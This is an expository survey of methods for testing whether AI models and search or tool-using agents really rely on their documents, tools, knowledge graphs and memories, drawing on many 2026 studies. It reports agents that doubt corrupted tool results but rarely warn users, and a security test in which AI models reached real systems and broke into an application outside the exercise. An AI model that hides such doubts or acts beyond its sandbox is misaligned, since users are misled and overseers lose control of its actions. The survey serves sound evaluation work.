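The Shapley value divides credit, so a nearly equal split doesn't mean that the model read both pages. It could have taken every answer from the pool page and used the council guide only when the pool page lacked the time. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a related point about two identical AI models, which each get a Shapley value of one half even though either can do the job alone. The calculation also takes much more computation as documents are added, because five documents have 32 possible combinations and ten have 1,024.

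For a sham test, it is usually enough to group the documents that state the same fact and replace each group together. This takes one extra arm per group.

### How often facts have copies

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in long reports, slides and papers. In one benchmark, 19.5% of test questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location listed as the evidence. Copies were especially common in financial reports, where they affected 14 of 26 questions. A language model annotated the copies, and a check by two people suggested that it had missed some and that the true overall rate was nearer 30%.

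They then tested the effect of hiding only the listed location, using questions that the model had answered correctly from a six-page extract in which the fact appeared more than once.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the listed location hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
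| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the listed location was hidden but not when every copy of the fact was hidden, so a single-location test would have missed their dependence on the document. The samples are small, but hiding random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers. Some answers survived both tests because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

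Finding the copies of a fact in a document is hard. Searching for a number is quick, but a figure such as "41%" can appear many times with different meanings. When Yuan and colleagues hid every block of text containing the key words or numbers, they hid three times as much of the document as when they hid only the blocks that a model judged to state the same fact. The model-checked method missed some copies, but it had 78% of the effect of hiding all the annotated copies.

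Removing a group shows that the answer depends on a fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model read. Making the copies differ can reveal more. For example, one run could use 5 p.m. on the pool page and 7 p.m. in the council guide, and another could swap the two times. If the assistant follows the pool page in both runs, it prefers that page when the two disagree, but it may still use them differently when they agree.

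### Repeated and conflicting documents

Copies of a document can also make a model more likely to give the answer it supports. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied this with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents arguing for one side or the other. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models either different documents or reworded versions of a single one, all opposing the answer the models gave without documents.

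| Model | Changed its answer, different documents | Changed its answer, reworded copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Repeating a document changed more answers than adding independent evidence did in all four models. With only one or two documents, different ones changed more of Llama's answers, but copies overtook them as the number of documents grew.

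Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. The average question had fewer than five real documents on each side, while a language model can write any number of rewordings. The rewordings may also have been clearer than the web text, three-quarters of which the labelling models had rated as weak evidence.

When the models started with one document on each side, they needed more evidence to change their answer, and repetition had less effect on Llama. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its closed-book answer when the document supporting it came first. A test that makes two copies disagree may therefore change how the model weighs them, so the tester should at least run the test with the documents in both orders.

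GroupQA also tests self-reports directly. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer the most if removed, and compared its reply with leave-one-out results. The two matched on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would match roughly 11% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the leave-one-out test, which has difficulty ranking documents that make the same argument.

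### When presentation moves the credit

If two pages support the same statement, the model has to choose which to cite, and the choice may depend on how they are presented. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested this with 113 pairs of pages that GPT-5.4 had found in its own searches, each pair containing two pages with evidence for the same fact. The researchers kept the record of each search fixed and had the model regenerate only the final answer. They varied the order of the two pages and presented one of them either as continuous prose or with headings, lists and tables.

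The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), and the competing page lost almost none. One page, about passport rules, received no citations as prose and three or four with structure. But structure didn't clearly make the model more likely to cite the page at all (an increase of 4.5 points, with an interval from -1.4 to 10.4).

The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When the researchers laid out the same words as a list, the results were inconsistent, so it isn't clear that formatting alone was responsible.

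Moving a page above its competitor in the search results raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and 0.0 points in a separate set of 56 pairs. The gap in the raw data was much larger. The model cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Most of that gap is probably because better pages rank higher.

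The experiment measures which page the model cites, not which one it used. It shows that citations can change when the evidence stays much the same, which is another reason to match a sham's layout to the original.

When Selvam and Ghosh reran identical inputs, whether the model cited a page changed in 15% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan could treat their main control rate as zero because their models gave the same output every time. A tester whose model varies its answers has to measure the control rate by running the unaltered input several times.

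### ProvenAI's four labels

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine citations with leave-one-out results. Their system gives each retrieved document one of four labels:

| | Removing it changes the output a lot | Removing it changes the output less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The answer cites it** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **The answer doesn't cite it** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

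The "uncited influential" label is a useful addition, because a check that starts from the citations would never examine those documents. To measure influence, the system removes each document in turn and calculates

Influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

Both changes range from 0 to 1. A document counts as influential if its score is at least both the median for that question and a fixed minimum.

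Faizan and Alharthi illustrate the labels with the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. Of the ten documents the model received, the system labelled one "used", one "hallucinated citation", seven "uncited influential" and one "low influence". The researchers suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

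The scores don't support such a strong reading. The ten scores averaged 0.97, so even the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the "hallucinated" source therefore changed the output considerably, though less than removing most of the others did. The measure also counts a change of wording as influence, even if the answer means the same. Replacing each document with a harmless paraphrase would show how much the wording changes after any edit.

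The problem with copies also affects the labels. If the pool's page and the council guide both give the closing time, the assistant may read the pool's page, cite it and still be labelled "hallucinated citation", because the guide supplies the same answer when the page is gone. Testing the two pages as a group would prevent this, and a separate label such as "redundant" would describe the cited page better.

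Another obstacle is the number of runs the test needs, which is 11 per question with ten documents. Faizan and Alharthi switched it off when they evaluated their system on all 7,405 questions, so they have no estimate of how common each label is.

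## Running the test on agents that search and call tools

In most of the tests so far, the model received a fixed set of documents. An agent that searches can respond to a sham by looking for other sources, so the tester has to check the whole run as well as the answer.

### What changes when there are several steps

Suppose the assistant searches for the pool's opening hours and opens the pool's page, which has been replaced by a sham with no Sunday closing time. It searches again, finds the time in the council's leisure guide and answers "6 p.m." This matches its answer in the run with the real page, even if it took that answer from the page. Only the extra search and the new citation show that the sham had an effect.

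An agent can also depend on a document that doesn't contain the answer. For example, an assistant looking for the town pool's opening hours might first find a news item announcing that the pool is now called the Riverside Centre. The item doesn't give the hours, but the assistant uses the new name in its next search and finds the timetable. Without the news item, it might never have found the timetable.

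A third complication is that the agent may never read the sham. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had two agents retry questions they had got wrong by searching a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Putting a page with the answer at the top of the first search results often made no difference, because the agents didn't open it. Giving them the decisive passage directly, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs.

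*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) separates cases where an agent never finds the evidence from cases where it finds the evidence but doesn't use it correctly. A tester therefore has to check that the altered text reached the agent, and count runs without an answer separately from wrong answers.

### Replaying a run from a fixed point

The basic procedure is to change one tool result and replay everything after it:

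1. Run the agent normally and log its instructions, tool descriptions, messages, queries and results, along with the model version and settings.
2. Choose a result that the agent received and write a matched sham for it.
3. Restore the run to the moment before that result arrived, keeping the earlier steps exactly as logged.
4. Return the sham through the tool, in the tool's usual format, and let the agent continue.
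5. Replay from the same point with the original result. Repeat both kinds of replay several times.
6. For every replay, record the answer, the next query, the number of further tool calls and the citations.

These invented results show why the answer alone isn't enough:

| What the assistant did | 20 replays with the original page | 20 replays with the sham |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered "6 p.m." | 19 | 17 |
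| Searched for another source next | 1 | 18 |
| Average number of further searches | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Cited the pool's page for the time | 19 | 1 |

The assistant gave only two fewer correct answers, but it clearly detected the missing closing time and compensated by searching further.

The replays with the original result measure the noise floor, which is how much the agent's actions vary when the result is unchanged. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next token. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the logged actions.

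A replay also has the agent make every later decision again. If the tester compares sham replays only with the original run, differences caused by those new decisions can look like effects of the sham. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this problem in an artificial four-step run, where redrawing a step with no connection to the outcome had exactly the same measured effect as redrawing the decisive search.

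In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. They restore a simulated shop by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the log byte for byte. The agent then continues five times after the replacement action and five times after its original action. They call the second set a "paired placebo" and subtract its success rate from that of the first set. The same subtraction works with sham documents as the control.

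The difference between the two sets of replays is a total effect, which includes any change in the agent's later searches. To estimate the direct effect, which excludes those changes, the tester keeps the later steps as they were in the original run and has the agent rewrite only its answer. The drawback is that the agent might never have made those later searches after reading the sham.

A result can affect the outcome even when its total effect is zero. In Mahale's example, a search returns 0 or 1, a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time, and the outcome is the average of the two values. When the tool call reverses the value, the average is ½ regardless of what the search returned. Changing the search result then has no total effect, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out. But if the later value is held fixed,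 redrawing the search result changes the outcome by 0.25 on average.

### Changing one result or every result

If only one result is replaced, the agent can still look elsewhere, so the test shows only whether it needed that particular result. Testing whether the answer depended on the tool at all requires replacing the fact everywhere the agent might find it.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tests models that zoom in on parts of an image. One test replaces a single close-up, and another replaces every close-up in the run. The paper also notes that zooming may make a model more confident in its first guess, whatever the close-up shows, which is another reason to keep the tool call in the sham arm.

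Changing every result is harder because the tester can't predict what the agent will search for. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) solved this by replacing the search tool with a language model that wrote one document for each query. The researchers could make the documents irrelevant, false or apparently untrustworthy. The irrelevant ones were off-topic shams, about some other question. The experiment covered 12 systems, all built on small models, with up to 100 tool calls per question.

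When every document was irrelevant, accuracy fell sharply for all 12 systems, but they failed in different ways. Search-R1 gave wrong answers to 79.2% of questions, up from 19.5% with good documents. Versions of GPT-5 mini and nano set to reason briefly tended to answer "I don't know", while those set to reason at length tended to keep searching until they reached the limit. Across all three kinds of bad document, the average weighted count of tokens and searches per run nearly doubled.

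When every document was false, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of much harder search questions, accuracy fell almost to zero. Closed-book runs showed the same pattern, so the correct HotpotQA answers probably came from memory. Tests of agents therefore need closed-book runs as much as tests with fixed documents do.

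### Documents that lead to the next search

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used replays to look for documents that help an agent without containing the answer. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, could search Wikipedia up to four times per question and saw up to ten passages per search. They sampled 1,000 HotpotQA questions, deleted one passage at a time and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 observations.

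One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. The first search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. It mentioned neither a party nor the environment, so on its own it was no help in answering the question. But the agent used Lingle's name in its next query, which found a passage giving her party. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that without the first passage, the agent never learns whose party to look up.

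The example is less convincing because the paper says elsewhere that the agent also read at the first step that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. If both passages came from the same search, the agent might have answered without the passage that called Lingle the sixth governor.

The study gave each passage two scores. The first was its usefulness alone, meaning how much it improved the answer of a model that saw only that passage and the question. The second was its effect on the run, which combined three changes after deletion:

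- how much worse the final answer was
- how much less relevant evidence the next query found
- how many extra turns the agent needed

The researchers rescaled each change to a range of 0 to 1 and added up the results. A passage whose deletion changed nothing scored 1.4, and a score above 1.4 meant the passage had helped on balance.

The correlation between the two scores was −0.026, so a passage's usefulness on its own was almost unrelated to its effect on the run. A passage counted as a "bridge" if it didn't help the single-passage model but scored above 1.4. Bridges made up 35.7% of the observations.

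Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the 35.7% is not separate evidence for the hidden importance of such passages. Only 3.3% of observations involved a passage that helped the single-passage model, while 36.85% scored above 1.4. If the two scores were unrelated, 35.6% of observations (96.7% × 36.85%) would still be bridges.

The single-passage model was also very weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers' average word overlap with the correct ones was 0.017 with a passage and 0.012 without. In *CUE-R*, by comparison, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages. Judging usefulness by search-ranking scores instead gave 27.2% bridges, but this check left out the 59% of observations where two ranking methods disagreed. All the results come from one small agent.

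The agent used Lingle's name from a passage in its next query, but a passage can count as a bridge even if the agent takes nothing from it. A separate analysis measured how often names from the passages appeared in the next query. Names that helped distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. This fits the explanation, although some of the names may already have been in the question. The analysis didn't show that these names were concentrated in bridge passages.

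### How much could rerun noise explain?

The runs might often have changed even with all the passages left in place. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no replays of that kind, so there is no direct measure of how often.

The average effects were close to zero. Deleting a passage improved the final answer by 0.02 and the next query's results by 0.05, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and added 0.13 turns. The average combined score was 1.391, just below the no-effect value of 1.4. Many passages may have helped while others did about as much harm by distracting the agent, but random changes would also produce averages near zero, along with a correlation near zero and a large share of apparent bridges.

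The researchers expect the noise not to affect their overall conclusions, because they have tens of thousands of observations. This is a reasonable expectation for an average, but not for a count of scores above a threshold. Suppose 30% of runs change at random, half for the better and half for the worse. The average effect is zero, but 15% of the passages will still appear to have helped, however many observations there are.

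The actual noise may be much smaller, since the agent ran at temperature 0 on identical hardware and its runs were short. Noise can be larger in longer runs. *ReplayRCA* replayed 65 runs that had originally succeeded, five times each with the original action, and 24 of them succeeded in fewer than four replays.

Deleting a passage shortens the list and moves the later passages up, which could change the agent's next query even if the passage was irrelevant. An ordinary rerun wouldn't reveal this likely source of change, but replacing the passage with a matched sham would avoid it.

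### When tools return false answers

The most extensive evidence on corrupted tool results comes from Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a sub-agent and a code executor. The sub-agent was a second model that supposedly read documents and returned summaries, and the code executor ran programs the agent wrote.

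The web search test used 418 factual questions, with the search results edited to support a wrong answer. The sub-agent returned stored summaries of 45 papers and novels, each with one main claim replaced by a false one. For each of 300 arithmetic problems, the code executor ran the agent's program, then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. It also reversed the sign in half of the problems. The table gives the averages for these plausible corruptions. The adoption and override rates are defined as they were for edited documents.

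| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rates are more worrying than the adoption rates, since relying on a tool is reasonable when a model can't answer without it. All 14 models could name Laika, without searching, as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

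No model resisted corrupted results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search answers. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without the executor, but adopted 60.4% of the executor's false results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the false answers, and their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%.

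Models adopted less plausible values less often. When search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. Adoption was 36.9% for invented names and absurd numbers, perhaps because an invented name is at least the right kind of answer. Larger arithmetic errors lowered adoption from 35.5% to 24.5%. A second test of the sub-agent varied how the falsehood appeared rather than its plausibility. It added a false claim to the summary without removing a true one, and models repeated the false claim 27.3% of the time.

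Accuracy fell even more when a task needed two tools and both returned corrupted results. Six models had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. Their accuracy dropped from over 98% with correct results to between 20% and 26% with corrupted ones.

In these tests, every corrupted search supported the same wrong answer, and the code executor applied the same factor each time the agent ran a program for a given problem. Searching again therefore couldn't lead an agent to the correct answer. The rates might be lower if only one result were false.

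The tests also show why a sham should be delivered through the tool. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when the code executor returned them, but 1.8% when the same outputs came from the user and 3.8% when they appeared as background text. The models had no executor in those last two conditions, which may explain part of the gap. False search results had a large effect however they were delivered.

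### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. This suggests they noticed something was wrong, and their written reasoning sometimes confirms it.

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in runs where the agent adopted a false value as its answer. With the code executor, Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of these runs and the correct value in 64.2%. The smaller Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and the correct value in 73.0%.

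The rates were much lower for the two GPT models, but the researchers could read only summaries of those models' reasoning. A "conflict" could also be a doubt about rounding or formatting, so the 96.0% doesn't mean the model rejected the value that often.

The agents rarely told users about these doubts. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse, and excluding Muse the figure was 1.5%. A tester who reads only the final answers would miss most of the signs that an agent had questioned a result.

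### Verification prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six of the models. One told the model to compare tool results with what it already knew, one to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and one to disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows how accurate the models were when the tool results were correct and how often they adopted false results.

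| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption rate | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption rate | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
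| Code executor, adoption rate | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The comparison instruction reduced adoption the most for web search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models reject some correct results. The verification instruction reduced adoption by 4 to 10 points without making the models reject correct results. It might work better in ordinary use, because in these tests a second search only returned the same false answer.

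The researchers also added reliability labels to the false search results and told the models to take them into account. Adoption was 70.3% with a "Low" label, 74.9% with a "High" label, and 75.4% without labels or the extra instruction. They labelled only false results, so the experiment can't show whether a "Low" label would also make models reject true ones. Testing that would require putting each label on both true and false results, as in the example with official and unverified pages.

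### A plan made of shuffled words

Agents also get help from the harness, the software around the model that may supply plans, store information or check the work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested whether the content of a plan helps or whether any extra text would work as well.

The agents handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, such as changing orders and issuing refunds. In one arm, the agent received a plan that someone had written for the task. In the sham arm, it received words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count as the plan and the same markers around the text. A third arm had the basic instructions and no plan. A program checked the final state of the simulated shop to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

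| Comparison | Difference in success rate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real plan minus sham plan | 7.17 points | 1.15 to 13.36 |
| Sham plan minus no plan | 1.89 points | −3.45 to 7.09 |

The first comparison used 265 matched pairs of runs from four models on 23 tasks. The second checks whether the shuffled words confused the agents, which would also have made the real plan look good. There is no sign that they did, but the interval is too wide to rule out slight harm.

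The benefit of the real plan is uncertain. Leaving out either of the two models that gained most makes the interval include zero, and no single model's result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones, but this comparison was exploratory and covered few tasks.

The sham plan was unreadable, so the 7.17 points combine the effect of coherent text with the effect of relevant guidance. A well-written plan for a different task would separate the two, though it might mislead the agent. There is also no record of what the person who wrote the plans knew about the tasks. If that person had seen the correct solutions, the plans may have contained information that an ordinary planner wouldn't have.

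### Keeping false data away from real systems

An agent with access to email and a booking system might read a false closing time and cancel a swimming lesson or tell a club that the pool is shut. The test should therefore use simulated versions of any tool that can send messages, spend money or change records. Shah's replay software also uses simulated tools and does not cover real tools with side effects.

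Checking the agent's work after it finishes doesn't solve this. In the simulated shop, a second check of this kind rejected 61% of the runs that had ended wrongly, but Zhang and colleagues point out that rejecting a run may leave its refunds and cancellations in place.

For search, the tester can store real results in advance and edit the copies. If the agent makes a new query, the test software can fetch real results and alter them before the agent sees them, as Yang and colleagues did. They also saved the edited results, so the same query always returned the same text. Neither method requires putting the false version on a public website, where other people or search engines might find it. Rousseau and colleagues generated their false documents only for the experiment, and plan to put a warning on any examples they publish.

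A tester also has to make sure that a simulation is cut off from the outside world. Fortune (2026) describes security tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. In one test, Claude thought it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates. A software package from that test was publicly available for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. In another test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the application wasn't part of the exercise.

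The same mistake could let an agent act on a sham input in the real world, although these were not sham-document tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access or aggressively tries to leave its test environment. The safeguard blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

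For the pool assistant, a simpler arrangement is enough. The test copy has no passwords for real accounts and can connect only to the stored pages and simulated tools. The tester also turns off the copy's long-term memory, or erases it after each run, so that a false closing time can't appear later in an answer to a real swimmer.

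## Scrambling knowledge graphs and stored memories

The source under test can also be an agent's long-term memory or a database of facts. Because both hold many small items, a tester can scramble the contents instead of writing a sham for each item. Scrambling keeps all the pieces but changes which ones go together.

### Keeping the form and losing the facts

A knowledge graph stores facts that each link one thing to another by a named relation. In the fact "Pool – closes on Sunday at – 6 p.m.", the pool is the head and 6 p.m. is the tail.

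*The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) describes two ways to scramble a knowledge graph. Endpoint permutation shuffles the list of heads and the list of tails separately and leaves the relations in place. Degree-preserving rewiring repeatedly picks two facts at random and exchanges their tails. The table shows a possible result of each method for four facts, along with a stricter form of rewiring that exchanges tails only between facts with the same relation.

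| Original | Endpoints permuted | Tails swapped | Tails swapped within a relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool – closes on Sunday at – 6 p.m. | Pool – closes on Sunday at – Station Road | Pool – closes on Sunday at – Station Road | Pool – closes on Sunday at – 4 p.m. |
| Library – closes on Sunday at – 4 p.m. | Pool – closes on Sunday at – 4 p.m. | Library – closes on Sunday at – Mill Lane | Library – closes on Sunday at – 6 p.m. |
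| Pool – is on – Mill Lane | Library – is on – 6 p.m. | Pool – is on – 4 p.m. | Pool – is on – Station Road |
| Library – is on – Station Road | Library – is on – Mill Lane | Library – is on – 6 p.m. | Library – is on – Mill Lane |

All three scrambled graphs keep the original's words and degrees (the number of facts each thing appears in). Tail swapping also keeps each head's relations, but endpoint permutation doesn't, so the pool now has two closing times and no street.

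With only four facts, either of Syed's methods leaves one true on average, so the tester has to check the result and scramble again if necessary. A scrambled graph also contains false statements, so it can do harm by itself. The strict version would be the most natural-looking input for a language model, but it is a set of counterfactual edits, with the library's closing time as the foil for the pool's.

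### Early models that coped with altered graphs

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) found that some models did nearly as well with heavily altered graphs as with the real ones. These models, which predate today's chatbots, had one part that processed the question and another that processed ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. The researchers trained each model with the real graph, then altered every fact and tested the model without further training. The table shows the share of correct answers for one model, MHGRN, on two question collections.

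| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (text-only model) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between facts | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Tails replaced at random | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Original, with the graph part's output set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

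On OpenBookQA, the model kept almost all its accuracy with only ten facts left. A likely reason appears in the last row, where the graph part contributed nothing during the test but the model still kept about three-quarters of its lead over the text-only model. Most of that lead therefore probably came from differences between the models, so a fair no-graph arm removes the graph from the same model instead of using a different one.

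On CommonsenseQA, simple scrambling eliminated the gain. The dataset was built from ConceptNet, so the graph was more likely to contain facts the questions needed. Graphs altered by the trained program kept over half of the gain, but the researchers had rewarded the program for choosing replacements that preserved accuracy. The result therefore shows only that some badly wrong graphs still help.

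The effect also depended on the model. In film recommendation, swapping relations made no difference to either of two models, but replacing the tails removed about two-thirds of the gain that one of them, RippleNet, got from the graph.

Models of this kind can explain an answer by showing the most heavily weighted path through the graph. Three people rated the relevance of such paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. The ratings averaged about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with both the real graph and the trained program's version. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but the scores give little reason to treat the paths as explanations.

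### Why random facts helped in KAPING

Later systems put facts from a graph directly into a language model's prompt. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) described one called KAPING in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*. It looks up the people and things named in the question and adds the ten facts about them most similar to the question. They compared this with adding no facts and with adding ten random facts. The table shows average accuracy across 11 models, all now old.

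| Questions and graph | No facts | Random facts | KAPING's facts | Random sets that contained the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQSP, Freebase | 29.6% | 37.2% | 47.9% | 25.1% |
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 32.9% | 38.3% | 50.7% | 22.6% |
| Mintaka, Wikidata | 26.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% | 11.5% |

Random facts beat no facts on average in all three tests, but the last column shows that the random facts were poor shams. They were about the things in the question, so they often included the answer.

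The effect of random facts also varied by model, which the average doesn't show. The smallest model's accuracy on WebQSP with Freebase rose from 7.0% to 21.6%. The largest, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gained about 2 points on that test but lost 7 and 5 points on the two Wikidata tests. It already answered far more questions correctly without added facts, so there were fewer errors for a lucky fact to fix and more correct answers that a distracting fact could change.

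### Shuffled graphs and scientific hypotheses

In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 problems in battery science and asked for a hypothesis that might solve each one. Each problem had a graph of about 16 facts. One control used another problem's graph. The other kept the problem's own graph but shuffled the relation labels, so that a cause of failure might be labeled as a remedy.

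The table shows two of their measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1. "Tails named" is the share of the supplied graph's tails that the hypothesis mentions. "Role words" is the share of relation types for which the hypothesis uses typical vocabulary, such as "because" for a mechanism. A positive number means the real graph scored higher, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05 before correction for multiple tests.

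| Model | Tails named, real minus other problem's | Tails named, real minus shuffled | Role words, real minus other problem's | Role words, real minus shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.290* | −0.038* | +0.003 | +0.187* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.038 | −0.024 | +0.013 | +0.010 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.008 | −0.090* | +0.007 | −0.080* |

The effect of shuffling the labels varied by model and measure, so a tester who picked a single result could draw almost any conclusion. Shuffling lowered Gemini's use of role words but slightly raised the number of tails it named. Mistral scored higher on both measures with shuffled labels, although Sourav and colleagues say that shuffling degraded it.

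Neither measure shows that a model understood the facts. Shuffling leaves the same set of labels in the graph, so the role-word score doesn't measure whether the hypothesis gave the right role to the right thing. A model can also name tails just by copying them. In a smaller check with repeated runs, Llama named 86% of the tails in the real graph and 88% of those in another problem's graph.

The models also knew some of this material already. When Sourav and colleagues scored every hypothesis against the same full graph, even those written without a graph contained a substantial part of its content.

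### A learner with no prior knowledge

Syed's experiments avoid that problem because the agents start with no knowledge of the task. They learn by trial and error in a simple grid world, where they must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The graph contains facts such as "key – opens – door". One method uses the graph as a mask, which forbids actions it doesn't support. Another uses it for reward shaping, which gives small bonuses for progress the graph describes.

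The scores below average 30 runs and are higher when the agent learns faster.

| Use of the graph | Real graph | Endpoints permuted | No graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reward shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Scrambling removed most or all of the benefit, so the agents depended on the facts in the graph, not just on having one. A simpler learner gave the same result with both scrambling methods. With the mask, it scored 0.38 with the real graph and 0.26 with no graph, compared with 0.29 after endpoint permutation and 0.21 after degree-preserving rewiring.

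The harm from false facts depended on how the agent used them. When Syed replaced the tails of the three essential facts with wrong ones, agents with reward shaping learned about as fast as those with no graph. Agents with the mask never solved the task, because the mask usually blocked them from picking up the key or opening the door.

### Swapping one memory for another

Replacing a memory in a running system can disturb the system regardless of what the new memory contains. To control for this, the tester performs a sham substitution, taking a record out and putting the same record back through the same software. The tester then compares the result with that of swapping in a record from another episode.

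*Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with a simulated robot arm. The robot saw a coloured cube, which then disappeared, and had to pick the cube of the same colour from a set of three or five. It attempted each task twice, and the researchers altered its stored records before the second attempt. The table shows how often the alteration turned success into failure or failure into success in 388 pairs of runs.

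| Change to the records | Outcomes that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (exact repeat) | 0% |
| The smallest possible change to the stored numbers | 11.9% |
| Records from another episode with the same key fact | 13.1% |
| Records from another episode with a different key fact | 14.2% |

About one outcome in seven changed when a swap altered the remembered fact, but nearly as many changed when a swap left the fact the same. The difference was about 1 point (90% confidence interval −2.3 to 4.4). A reader who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that the fact determined about one outcome in seven.

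The exact repeat did not use the software that installs new records, so the 11.9% combines any effect of that software with the effect of the tiny numerical change. Reinstalling identical records with the software would have separated the two effects.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the swapped records reached the robot's decisions. As the robot acts, it merges new observations into old records. In 70% to 83% of the swapped runs, every decision drew on at least one swapped record that was still intact. These figures understate how often swapped content reached the decisions, because a merged record keeps most of its swapped contents. Still, the small difference between the swaps applies only to memories as the robot received them, some of which had been merged with new observations.

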